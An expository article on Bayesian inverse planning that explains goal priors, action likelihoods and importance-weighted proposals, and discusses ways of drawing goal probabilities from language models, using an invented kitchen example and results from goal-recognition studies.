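# Language-model priors over goals in Bayesian inverse planning

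## Inferring goals from behaviour, and the places a language model can occupy

Inverse planning infers a person's goals from their actions. An observer lists the goals the person might have, asks what a roughly sensible person with each goal would do, and favours the goals under which the observed actions make most sense. The name comes from a comparison with vision. Computer graphics produces an image from a scene, and vision recovers the scene from the image. Similarly, planning produces actions from a goal, and inverse planning recovers the goal from the actions. Cognitive scientists developed the method in the 2000s as a theory of how people understand one another. Researchers in robotics and AI have since used it for assistants that must help people who have not stated their goals explicitly.

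A person's actions alone rarely identify their goal. Someone who fills a kettle may want tea or may be about to cook pasta, and an observer who has to choose relies on what people usually do in that kitchen at that hour. Bayesian inverse planning represents these expectations as a goal prior, the probability of each goal before considering the person's actions. For a long time researchers wrote the prior by hand or gave every goal the same probability. More recently, some have tried to derive it from a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. That text includes many descriptions of people in kitchens, so the model's predictions may carry some information about what people do there.

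### From a goal to actions, and back

The observer starts with a list of candidate goals and a planner, which is a program that takes a goal g and the current situation and computes Q(a,g) for each available action a. Q(a,g) is the expected total number of steps, seconds or units of effort the person needs to reach g if they take action a now and act sensibly afterwards.

A perfectly efficient person would always take the action with the lowest Q. Real people dawdle and forget where the pan is, so inverse planning makes a softer assumption, the Boltzmann rule:

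P(a|g) = exp(−β Q(a,g)) / Σ exp(−β Q(a′,g))

The sum runs over every action a′ open to the person, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The action likelihood P(a|g) is the probability that the person would take action a if they had goal g. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the lowest-cost action. Suppose the person has only two actions, one that reaches the goal at a total cost of 5 and another at 7. With β = 0, the person picks each with probability 0.5. The lower-cost action has probability 0.88 with β = 1 and 0.998 with β = 3. Some papers define Q as a value, where more is better, and write exp(+βQ), which is the same rule with cost treated as negative value.

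Bayes' rule then turns the planner's forward predictions into a judgement about goals:

P(g|a) ∝ P(a|g) P(g)

P(g) is the goal prior, and P(g|a) is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer multiplies prior by likelihood for each candidate goal and rescales the products to sum to one. For a second action, the observer repeats the calculation with the posterior as the new prior. The calculation is often easier to follow in odds, the probability of one goal divided by that of another, because each action multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two goals' likelihoods.

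*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) is the standard reference for this method. It opens with the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, and runs back the other way. An observer who assumes she has one fixed destination can explain the turn only as noise, which means a low β. An observer who allows that she changed her mind, or had a letter to post first, can still treat her as efficient. The fitted values of β followed the same pattern when Baker and colleagues compared their models with the judgements of 16 people watching dots move through mazes. The single-goal model matched the judgements best at β = 0.5, and the model in which goals may change matched best at β = 2.0. So β partly measures how well the list of goals suits the person, and a competent person looks erratic when the list leaves out their true goal.

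### Why several goals fit the same actions

Most useful actions serve more than one goal. Baker and colleagues give the example of a head chef who sends a line cook for two raw eggs, a step toward making either a frittata or a soufflé. In one of their mazes, the shortest routes to goals A and B followed the same path around a wall. Viewers watching a dot take that path divided their belief about evenly between the two goals until the dot cleared the wall and turned. They could not have done better, because the evidence up to that point was the same for both goals.

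An action can also be evidence against a goal because of what the person did not do. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went around the wall, viewers lowered their ratings of goal B early, because anyone heading for B would have gone through the gap. The planner reproduces this because the long route has a high Q for B once a short one exists.

How much ambiguity remains about the goal depends on the setting. In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, measured it in several artificial domains by counting how many goals tied for most likely. In one domain, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. An average of 6 words tied after the observer had seen a tenth of the agent's actions, 2.23 after half of them, and 1.13 after all of them. Their kitchen domain had only three goals: preparing breakfast, lunch or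 dinner. The average there stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 however many actions were observed, probably because the observer saw only which objects and appliances the person used, and some objects, such as a loaf of bread, are used for more than one meal.

Ramírez and Geffner gave every goal the same prior in these tests. With equal priors, goals that tie on likelihood also tie in the posterior. More computation cannot break the tie, which requires another observation or an unequal prior.

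### A kitchen at seven in the evening

An invented example shows how much the prior can matter. A person walks into a kitchen at 7 pm, and an assistant considers four possible goals. Its prior gives 0.70 to cooking pasta, 0.15 to making tea, 0.10 to setting the table and 0.05 to feeding the cat.

Entropy measures the uncertainty in such a distribution. It is the sum of −P(g) log₂ P(g) over the goals, in bits, and is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions an observer would need to identify the goal. Four equally probable goals have an entropy of 2 bits, and the assistant's prior has 1.32. A low entropy does not show that a prior is good, since the entropy would still be 1.32 bits if the assistant had put 0.70 on feeding the cat and 0.05 on pasta.

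Now the person fills a kettle. Nearly every plan for making tea starts this way, so the likelihood of this action given that goal is 0.8. Someone making pasta might also start this way, but might first take out a pan or look for the packet, so the likelihood is 0.3. For the table and the cat, filling a kettle is a detour, so the likelihood is 0.05 each.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of filling the kettle | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior from a uniform prior |
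|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook pasta | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.2100 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Make tea | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.1200 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Set the table | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Feed the cat | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Pasta is the most probable goal, with a posterior probability of 0.62. If the assistant had started from a uniform prior of 0.25 for each goal, the same behaviour and likelihoods would have made tea the most probable, at 0.67.

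The kettle action has probability 0.8 under tea and 0.3 under pasta, a ratio of 2.67, so pasta stays more probable only if its prior is more than 2.67 times that of tea. Here it is 4.67 times as large, and the odds after the kettle are 1.75 to 1 for pasta. A second action that favoured tea as strongly would reduce the odds to 0.66 to 1, making tea more probable. The prior therefore has the most influence early, when an assistant also has the most help left to give. An assistant that fetches the pasta pan after seeing only the kettle is acting mainly on its expectations about what the person wants at seven o'clock.

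### From hand-written goals to learned expectations

Programs that infer a person's plan are older than Bayesian inverse planning. Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s called the task plan recognition. In most of their systems, an expert wrote a library of known plans for each goal, and the program matched the observed actions against it. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a description of what actions do and used a general-purpose planner to construct the plans. This early version kept a goal only if the observed actions lay on an optimal plan for it, so one unnecessary detour could rule out every candidate, including the true goal.

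Their 2010 paper fixed this by using probabilities. For each goal, the planner runs twice, to find the lowest-cost plan that contains the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that does not. A Boltzmann rule converts the difference between the two costs into a likelihood. Suppose an agent that moves only along a grid has three possible targets, one straight above it and the others above it to the left and right, and its first step is upward. That step lies on an optimal route to all three, but only the target straight above requires a longer route if the agent starts any other way. That target therefore predicts the step best and, if the priors are equal, gets the highest posterior. The method still takes the list of goals and their prior as given.

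The psychological work had the same limitation from the start. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, which preceded their maze study, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe showed 16 people a cartoon mouse running to a piece of cheese. In one condition, the mouse always passed through an unmarked spot in the middle of the box on its way. People at first expected it to take the direct route on the next run, but grew more confident of the detour with each run they watched. The model reproduced this shift with a prior that favoured simple goals ("get to the cheese") over complex ones ("get to the cheese by way of that spot") by a constant factor, which the researchers built in. They remarked that in general the prior "may have to be learned".

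In the 2009 study, "prior" mostly meant an assumption about the structure of goals. One model assumed a single fixed goal, another allowed the goal to change, and a third allowed a stop on the way. The changing-goal model correlated with viewers' judgements at 0.97 and the fixed-goal model at 0.82, but a crude rule of thumb, that the dot wants whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. The rule failed clearly only on a small set of paths where the latest steps were ambiguous and the earlier ones were not. When viewers had to judge in hindsight what the dot had been after at an earlier moment, the changing-goal model reached 0.95, the rule 0.91 and the fixed-goal model 0.57. These results are good evidence that people combine a whole path with assumptions about goals, but weaker evidence about everyday priors, because the experimenters had marked the three possible targets on the screen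 as A, B and C.

Baker's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012), extended the approach from goals to beliefs and to social aims such as chasing and fleeing. The lists of hypotheses remained short, partly because inference was slow. With 20 candidate words, Ramírez and Geffner's method had to solve 40 planning problems for each inference, which took an exact planner between 20 and 35 minutes. A fast approximate planner needed under a minute but often missed the true word. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reduced the computation by assuming that people plan only a few steps ahead. Its program extends a hypothetical plan only when the person has acted past the end of it. A human modeller still specified the possible goals and the prior over them.

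When planning takes less computation, inverse planning can consider longer lists of goals, but priors over longer lists are harder to write. An expert can weigh four goals in one kitchen, but nobody can do this for every room, hour and household an assistant might encounter. In *Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Lunis and colleagues (2023) describe this difficulty and propose language models as a stand-in for the statistical knowledge that people bring to such judgements. They gave a model a description of the context, took goal probabilities from it, and used these as the prior in an inverse-planning calculation. They found this prior usefully informative compared with a "structural baseline prior". Their one-page abstract contains no figures and does not report the size of the gain.

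*Large language models can provide normative assumptions*, an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, makes a related argument. One of its examples is a chess match between Garry Kasparov and his daughter, in which he presumably cared more about her enjoying the game than about winning. An observer who assumes that chess players want to win would misread every weak move he made. The post reports that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, handled this and a few similar stories reasonably well. The test was informal and used the author's own choice of cases, but it illustrates the kind of knowledge at issue, which no planner contains.

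The most recent work drops the fixed list. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* describes a setting in which a person's possible goals are unbounded and change during a conversation. Its method extracts candidate goals from the dialogue as sentences, prompts a language model to simulate users with different intentions, and uses the simulated answers to infer a distribution over the candidates.

### Four places for a language model

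"Inverse planning with a language model" can mean several quite different calculations, depending on which quantity in Bayes' rule comes from the model.

The language model may supply the goal prior, P(g). The assistant describes the kitchen and the time of day to the model and obtains a probability for each possible goal, such as making pasta or tea. A planner handles the rest of the inference. Any error in these probabilities multiplies the odds between goals by a constant factor, which skews the inference until evidence from the person's actions outweighs it.

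A language model may supply a proposal, a distribution used only to suggest goals when there are too many to plan for. Papers write the proposal as Q(g), which is unrelated to the cost Q(a,g). Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues used no language model for their proposal, which suggested goals close to the person's current position. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues draw suggestions from statistics on which subgoals tend to occur together, then filter them by inverse planning.

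A proposal should affect only the effort of finding the answer, not the answer itself. Each suggested goal is weighted by P(g) P(a|g) / Q(g), where dividing by Q(g) corrects for the bias of the suggestions. Suppose the language model suggests pasta in 70 of 100 draws, tea in 15, setting the table in 10 and feeding the cat in 5, while the assistant's actual prior is uniform. The factor P(g) / Q(g) is then 0.25/0.70, or 0.36, for each pasta draw and 0.25/0.15, or 1.67, for each tea draw. After the kettle, tea leads with 0.67, as in the last column of the table. If the programmer leaves out the division, pasta leads with 0.62, and the language model has unintentionally become the goal prior. The 2023 abstract on informative goal priors uses language models as both proposal and prior, which is legitimate as long as the calculation keeps the two roles separate.

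A language model may also replace the planner in supplying the action likelihood, P(a|g). It then estimates, for example, how probable it is that someone who wants tea would fill the kettle now. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) takes this approach, using a language model to generate the hypotheses and likelihood functions and a separate Bayesian model to compute the posterior. This removes the need for an exact description of the kitchen, but it also loses the planner's guarantee that a route judged shorter really is shorter.

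Finally, the model may supply the utterance likelihood, P(u|g), the probability that someone with a given goal or plan would have said what the person said. For example, "Could you get the milk?" is more likely to come from someone making tea than from someone boiling pasta. Language models are well suited to scoring sentences in this way. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known system in this field, the CLIPS assistant (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search). CLIPS uses a uniform goal prior, and its language model scores only the instructions.

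A language model can also occupy places other than these four. Ying, Truong and colleagues, in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, use language to build a new model of the person and the surroundings for each situation before inferring goals. A system may also use language models in two places at once, and then a good overall score does not show which use produced it. CLIPS avoids this problem, but its results are evidence about scoring instructions, not about language models as goal priors.

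## Drawing up the list of candidate goals

Bayes' rule can only compare goals on the assistant's list, whichever part of the calculation a language model supplies. A goal missing from the list effectively has a prior of zero. Zero times any likelihood is zero, so no later action can raise that goal's probability.

Suppose the person who filled the kettle in the earlier example wants a hot-water bottle, which is not among the assistant's four goals. After the kettle, the assistant gives pasta 0.62 and tea 0.36. The person then takes a rubber bottle out of a drawer and unscrews its stopper. Neither action is a sensible step towards any listed goal, so the planner might give each a likelihood of 0.005 under all four. Because these likelihoods are equal across goals, they cancel when the assistant rescales the products to sum to one, and pasta stays at 0.62. The only sign of the problem is that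 the sum before rescaling falls from 0.34 to about 0.000008, and a program that reports only the posterior discards that sum.

Researchers have usually assumed that the list of candidate goals contains the true one. This is part of the standard definition of goal recognition, which *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) follows. In that paper's example, someone stacks lettered blocks, and the candidate goals are RED, BED and SAD. An observer with that list would have to choose among the three even if the tower spelled BAD. According to *GRAIL* (2026), a closed and known set of goals remains the standard formulation, and dropping it requires extra tools, such as a way to notice that behaviour fits no known goal. *ODGR* (2024) lets the set change over time. When a visitor enters a museum, for instance, the candidate goals become its exhibitions. The observer still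 receives each new set as an input.

### Writing, enumerating or sampling

A hand-written list works where the setting limits the goals, as in a maze with three marked exits. Elsewhere, people invent more goals than a designer would think of. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to make up goals for a simple game. On each attempt, the player makes a single decision, choosing the power and angle at which to launch a ball. The game had only five basic layouts, but the researchers collected 394 goals, such as sending the ball over a conveyor belt and into a bin without touching a portal. To infer goals from people's shots, they gave the program a fixed set to choose from and left inference over open-ended goals for later.

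Goals can be fully enumerated when some rule generates all of them. If the goal is to spell an English word with nine to eleven lettered blocks, a dictionary supplies the complete list of several hundred words. No such list exists for the things people do in kitchens, so those goals can't be fully enumerated. The computation needed for exact inference is proportional to the number of goals, the planning effort per goal and the number of actions observed.

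The remaining option is to sample candidates from a language model given a description of the scene. Ying and colleagues have a model list the possible goals from the description, and their system then assumes a uniform prior over them. Their test cases involve food trucks, astronauts collecting packages and players collecting gems. In these cases the scene largely determines the candidates, so the tests measure whether a model can transcribe a list of goals more than whether it can think of one.

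In *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a person steers a robot by remote control and the robot offers to take over. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, lists the skill and object pairs that are feasible in the scene, such as pouring pasta into a pot. It leaves out "place" when the gripper is empty. Another call to the model picks one candidate. Thirteen participants completed 88.9% of tasks with this system, 76.4% without help and 45.0% with an older Bayesian method that infers the target from the steering history. These figures do not isolate the value of the list, because the model also uses common sense to choose from it. Only the objects on the list are open-ended, since the skills come from a fixed library.

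A language model can list irrelevant or duplicate goals. *AutoToM* (2025), which generates its hypotheses with a language model, sometimes proposes ones unrelated to the problem, and its likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. Similar entries also distort the prior. Suppose a model lists "make tea", "brew a cup of tea", "prepare a hot drink" and "cook pasta", and the programmer gives each the same probability. Tea then has a prior of about 0.75 because three of the four entries describe it. A uniform prior over a sampled list therefore means little unless the duplicates are merged first.

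A system can also infer goals without a list. *I See What You Want* (2026) describes a vision-language model, fine-tuned on 6,600 remote-control episodes, that states the operator's current action and overall mission in free text. Its mission descriptions scored 0.821 for semantic similarity to the correct ones, while the best comparison model scored 0.564. However, a single description does not give probabilities for the possible goals, so an assistant that receives only "making pasta" has no probability for "making tea" to update when the person reaches for a cup.

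### Open-ended sequential inverse plan search

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combine sampling with inverse planning in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*. Their method, open-ended sequential inverse plan search (open-ended SIPS), keeps a small collection of weighted goals and revises it after every action. It belongs to a family of algorithms called sequential Monte Carlo, or particle filters, in which a particle is one hypothesis with its weight. After each action, the program goes through five steps:

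1. It draws N new goals from a proposal Q(g|s,a), which depends on the current state s and the latest action a.
2. For each new goal, it simulates how someone with that goal would have planned from the beginning. The goal's weight is the joint probability of the goal and all the actions so far, divided by Q. Leaving aside the details of planning, this is the prior times the likelihood of every action, divided by the probability of the suggestion.
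3. For each goal already in the collection, it extends the simulated plan and multiplies the weight by the likelihood of the latest action.
4. It resamples, drawing N goals from the whole collection in proportion to their weights, so that improbable goals tend to drop out.
5. It merges identical goals and adds their weights.

The simulation in step 2 has to start from the beginning. If a new goal were scored only on the latest action, it would have an unfair advantage over goals that had already lost probability for explaining earlier actions poorly.

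For example, suppose someone places the letter "i" on top of a tower that reads "nk". The program is likely to propose "pink" as the goal. The next move puts "t" on top of the "p" block. "Pink" is still a good completion of the tower's letters, but a person who wanted to spell it would now have to take the "t" off first. The planner therefore gives this move a low likelihood under "pink", and resampling will probably remove the word.

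### When a suggestion passes for a prior

The bias that dividing by Q corrects is worse when the suggestions are based on what the person has already done. In the kitchen example, with the same prior and likelihoods, a programmer might tell a language model that someone has just filled a kettle and ask for 100 guesses at their goal. Kettles appear in text mostly alongside tea, so the model might suggest tea 80 times, pasta 15 times, setting the table 3 times and feeding the cat twice.

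| Goal | Share of suggestions, Q | Prior × likelihood | Weight per suggestion | Correct posterior | Suggestions counted without weights | Q used as the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook pasta | 0.15 | 0.2100 | 1.40 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Make tea | 0.80 | 0.1200 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Set the table | 0.03 | 0.0050 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Feed the cat | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

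With the weights, 15 suggestions of pasta outweigh 80 of tea, and the posterior matches the one calculated earlier. Without weights, each goal's posterior probability is its share of the language model's suggestions. Using the suggestions as a prior gives tea a probability of 0.93, because this counts the kettle twice, once in the language model's prompt and again in the likelihood.

Better suggestions do not solve this. Suppose the model answered perfectly, giving 62% to pasta and 36% to tea. Using that answer as a prior and multiplying by the likelihood of filling the kettle would raise tea to 60%. That would be correct if the person had taken two actions like filling the kettle, but they have taken only one.

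A system can skip the division by Q if it merges duplicates and scores each distinct goal once by prior times likelihood, regardless of how often the model suggested it. The prior must still not depend on the evidence. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a system in which a language model writes short programs to explain an agent's behaviour. ROTE scores programs rather than goals, but the calculation has the same form. Its "prior" for a program is the probability the language model gave to the program's text after reading the observed history. ROTE multiplies this by the likelihood of the same history, so it counts the history twice. It still predicted people's next moves in a grid game about as well as other people did. The double counting may matter little for predicting the next action, but it makes the posterior look more certain than the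 evidence warrants.

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, leave out full importance weights because most commercial interfaces to language models do not return the necessary probabilities. Their program starts with four equally weighted written hypotheses about a person's thoughts. At each step, a language model rewrites every hypothesis in light of the latest action, and the program then uses the same action to set the weights. On a benchmark about people searching for objects at home, the program improved answers to belief questions for all four language models that they tested with and without it. On goal questions, accuracy fell for all four, by 2 to 15 percentage points, when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning. The experiment does not show whether leaving out the full weights caused this drop.

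### The Block Words experiment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested open-ended SIPS as an account of how people infer goals by having 100 participants play Block Words, a guessing game based on the lettered-block task that Ramírez and Geffner had used. Participants watched animations of blocks being stacked to spell a word and guessed the word. Earlier versions supplied 5 to 20 candidate words, but here the answer could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. Each of the 16 scenarios allowed between 145 and 807 such words. The animation paused at set points so that participants could add or remove guesses. The researchers treated a participant's current guesses as equally probable.

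The researchers based the prior on word frequencies in ordinary text, which they tempered, or flattened, because people's guesses ranged more widely than everyday usage. They generated proposals with a 5-gram model, a simple statistical model that predicts each letter from the few before it, and used no large language model for either step. The proposals were usually completions of the tower the person had just added to.

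The comparison covered open-ended SIPS, exact inference over every possible word, and the proposals alone with no inverse planning. The measure of agreement with people was intersection over union, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each word, divided by the sum of the larger ones. Identical distributions score 1, and two distributions that share half of their probability score 0.33.

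| Method | Overlap with people's guesses | Average probability given to the true word | Seconds per observed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 to 50 particles | 0.33–0.36 | 0.17–0.18 | 0.08–0.95 |
| Exact inference | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.31 |
| Proposals alone | 0.30–0.32 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.003 or less |

The guesses of two halves of the human participants overlapped at 0.44, and none of the methods came close to that. The differences between methods are small, and the researchers had tuned the models' settings to the same human guesses. They also excluded 175 of 800 scenario responses, 139 of them because the person only added guesses. Their reading of this as a failure to follow instructions is plausible, but the exclusion also removed the responses least like a filter's.

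Stronger evidence comes from scenarios designed to make some obvious guesses irrational, such as "pink" after the "t" lands on the "p". People were considerably more accurate than the proposals alone in these scenarios, so they were doing more than completing the letters in view.

Open-ended SIPS also gave the true word slightly more probability than exact inference did. An approximation can consistently do better than the exact calculation only if that calculation rests on wrong assumptions. The proposal's bias toward finishing the latest tower may have made up for a poor prior over words, although with 16 scenarios the difference could also be due to chance.

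In another set of scenarios, the first few moves appeared to spell one word but turned out to be preparation for another, much as the opening words of a garden-path sentence invite a wrong reading. After eight moves in one scenario, both the participants and open-ended SIPS with two particles put high weight on the wrong words "atom" and "custom". Exact inference was less prone to this mistake because it tracked every word from the start. Open-ended SIPS with more particles also tended to avoid it, since it proposes new goals after every action. People held on to their mistaken guesses for longer, which suggests that they do not generate new hypotheses at every step.

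The opposite difficulty arose with rare words. When the word was "chump", most people were drawn to "jump" and "hump" and thought of "chump" only at the twelfth and last move. Open-ended SIPS with two particles was equally late. Exact inference gave "chump" substantial probability by the tenth move, despite its low prior. Evidence can overcome a low prior, but only for goals on the list, and a goal that the proposal rarely suggests may never be included. If a language model suggests a hot-water bottle once in a hundred draws, 20 draws will include it about 18% of the time and 50 draws about 40%.

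### Adding and dropping goals while the person acts

Open-ended SIPS compensates for a poor initial list by proposing goals again after every action. Several recent systems do this with a language model. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a system for cooking with a robot. After each human action, a language model reads the person's stated preferences and the history of actions, removes goals the behaviour no longer supports, and adds others that now fit. A language model also scores how well each goal fits the history. BALI does not compute a prior, a planner-based likelihood or importance weights, so it does not separate a goal's prior plausibility from the evidence in the person's actions.

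Ghose and colleagues ran BALI in 967 simulated cooking sessions, once with an open list and once with a fixed list of the 30 recipes the simulated person might be making. The fixed list helped the robot act. When it asked no questions, it caused 1.92 unnecessary steps per session with the fixed list and 4.90 with the open one. But the true recipe was among its top three guesses 89% of the time with the fixed list and 98% with the open one, even though the fixed list included every possible answer. One possible reason is that a free-text guess is easier to count as correct than a choice among 30 recipes, many of them close variants. The simulated person never changed goals or made mistakes, so the test did not include the cases that most need a new hypothesis.

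ROTE starts with 30 programs as hypotheses and regenerates only those that predicted none of the last 20 actions correctly. This test is lenient, since random guessing among the six moves in its grid game would get about three right. Jha and colleagues found that regeneration improved early accuracy when the initial set was small, but that the benefit shrank as the set grew. A larger initial set can therefore partly replace regeneration, provided the language model's suggestions are varied enough.

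ROTE also sets a minimum probability of one in a million for every program. This keeps a listed hypothesis from reaching zero but does not help one missing from the list. Even a listed goal would need about 14 actions, each as informative as filling the kettle, to rise from one in a million to even odds with its main rival.

### Holding back probability for "something else"

Open-ended SIPS, BALI and ROTE can add goals, but they do not include a hypothesis that all the current candidates are wrong. Such a hypothesis needs a prior and a likelihood. Ideally, its likelihood would be the average of the likelihoods under all unlisted goals, weighted by how common each goal is, but nobody can calculate that. A workable substitute is to assume that someone with an unknown goal is equally likely to take any available action. If ten actions are available, each has a probability of 0.1.

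In the hot-water bottle example, the assistant would set aside part of its prior for "something else" and reduce the probabilities of the four listed goals in proportion. It would then watch the person fill the kettle, take out the rubber bottle and unscrew it. The listed goals would have the same likelihoods as before.

| Prior for "something else" | After filling the kettle | After taking out the bottle | After unscrewing the stopper |
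|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

The kettle lowers the probability of "something else" because pasta and tea explain it well, and the next two actions raise that probability. With a reserve twenty times larger, "something else" becomes the most probable goal only one action earlier. The choice of likelihood matters more, because the likelihood counts again with every action while the prior counts once. With a likelihood of 0.02 instead of 0.1 and a reserve of 0.05, the probability of "something else" would be just below 0.05 after all three actions. If the likelihood is too high, "something else" competes with goals that explain the behaviour well.

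As a different safeguard, Casper runs several calls to the vision-language model in parallel and offers help only when enough of them agree. This detects when the model is uncertain between two candidates, but if the true goal is missing from the list, the calls may all return the same wrong goal.

An assistant cannot fetch anything for "something else", so this hypothesis is mainly useful as a signal to request new suggestions or ask the person. If a language model then suggests a hot-water bottle, the new goal can take its prior from the reserve, for example 0.01 of the 0.05. With likelihoods of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8 for the three actions, its posterior probability would be 0.985. To get the 0.01, the model must be asked how often people fill hot-water bottles at seven in the evening, without any mention of the kettle, the drawer or the bottle.

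## Getting probabilities over goals out of a language model

A goal prior needs a probability for each candidate goal, but a language model gives probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Elicitation converts these token probabilities, or the answers the model generates from them, into probabilities over goals. Different elicitation procedures can produce very different priors from the same model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not name their procedure in the abstract where they proposed language models as goal priors. Most comparisons of procedures come from research on surveys, consumer choices and everyday predictions.

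### Scoring the text of each goal

In the most direct procedure, the programmer writes the context as an unfinished passage, such as "It is 7 pm. Someone walks into their kitchen. They are going to", and appends each goal in turn. The model returns the log-probability of each token given the text before it, and the programmer adds up those of the goal's tokens. For "cook pasta", the two tokens might have log-probabilities of −2.70 and −3.30, which sum to −6.00. To get a prior, the programmer exponentiates each goal's total and divides the result by the sum of the exponentiated totals for all four goals. The first column of probabilities in this invented table is the prior from the kitchen example.

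| Text of the goal | Sum of log-probabilities | Prior | Prior if pasta becomes "cook some pasta for dinner" | Prior from the average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cook pasta | −6.00 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| make tea | −7.54 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| set the table | −7.95 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| feed the cat | −8.64 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Before normalisation, the four texts have a combined probability of only 0.0035. The rest is spread over all other continuations of the passage, including other goals and other wordings of the same four goals. Normalising therefore assumes that each chosen wording captures about the same share of its goal's total probability, which can easily be false.

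Every additional token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below one, so longer descriptions tend to score lower. Suppose the pasta goal is worded as "cook some pasta for dinner", which scores −8.50. The goal is unchanged, but its prior falls from 0.70 to 0.16, and tea becomes the most probable goal. After the person fills the kettle, the posterior for tea is 0.83, compared with 0.36 under the original wording. Unusual words also lower the score, so "cook rigatoni" would score low too.

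A goal can also lose probability because people describe it in many ways, and its full probability is the sum over all its wordings. If "make a cup of tea" scores −7.70 and "brew tea" −9.50, adding their probabilities to that of "make tea" doubles the total for tea and raises its prior from 0.15 to 0.26. But pasta has other wordings too, and nobody can list them all. A compromise is to write every goal in the same grammatical form with common words, and to sum over the same number of paraphrases for each.

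Dividing by length, a seemingly easier fix, removes the penalty on long descriptions but rewards predictable filler words. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) compares ways of getting probabilities from language models, identifies length bias as a weakness of summed log-probabilities, and notes that the choice of normalisation matters. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) use inverse perplexity, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and rescale it to sum to one. The last column of the table applies this method to the kitchen example, counting two tokens for each of the first two goals and three for the others. Setting the table ranks first, at 0.35, because "the" is easy to predict after "set" and raises the average.

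### Reading the probabilities of option letters

A multiple-choice question avoids the problem of length. The prompt lists the goals as A, B, C and D, and the programmer reads the probability of each letter as the next token and rescales the four probabilities to sum to one. This needs only one pass through the model. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann et al., 2025) is a benchmark built from 20 datasets of human answers to surveys and experiments, with every question rewritten in this form with at most 26 options.

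The letters bring their own bias, since models tend to favour certain positions and certain labels. Shen and colleagues tested this on questions about personal values. They reversed the order of the labels, replaced letters with digits, and changed the style of the prompt. None of these changes alters the meaning of a question, yet the answers varied considerably, whether the researchers read the option tokens, scored whole answers or counted generated ones. With four goals, an assistant can ask four times and rotate the list so that each goal appears once in each position, then average. (A later section gives measurements of position bias in goal recognition itself.)

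Instruction-tuned models may also open their answer with a phrase or a refusal instead of a letter. The letters then share very little of the probability, and their ratios mean little. Shen and colleagues included a prompt that begins the model's answer with words like "I would select option", so that a letter is the natural next token.

### Asking for numbers and counting answers

The simplest procedure is to ask the model to write out probabilities for the goals that sum to one. Researchers call the result a verbalised distribution. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes a typical version, which is to ask three times, discard invalid answers, rescale the remaining ones to sum to one if needed, and average them. This works without access to log-probabilities because it uses only the model's text output.

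Hu and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models' verbalised distributions matched the distribution of human answers consistently and substantially better than their letter probabilities did. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses verbalised distributions for the same reason, citing an analysis by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto. That analysis also tested a hybrid in which the model writes a sequence of simulated answers, for instance 30 of them, and the researcher counts them. The hybrid did worse than verbalised distributions, and its short sequences add sampling error.

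When language models state probabilities, they typically err by giving round numbers and extremes. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models short everyday situations and asked how probable a statement was, before and after a new sentence that should raise or lower the probability. He compared asking for one number with asking for five candidate numbers and a weight for each. The second format reduced the share of answers at exactly 0 or 100% in all 15 configurations he tested, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In most configurations, though, it also made the stated probabilities respond less to the new sentence, by up to 13.7 points. Jhang asked about one statement at a time, so the figures do not transfer directly to a list of goals. But giving a goal probability 0 has the same effect as leaving it off the list, so every listed goal needs a small minimum probability, such as 0.01.

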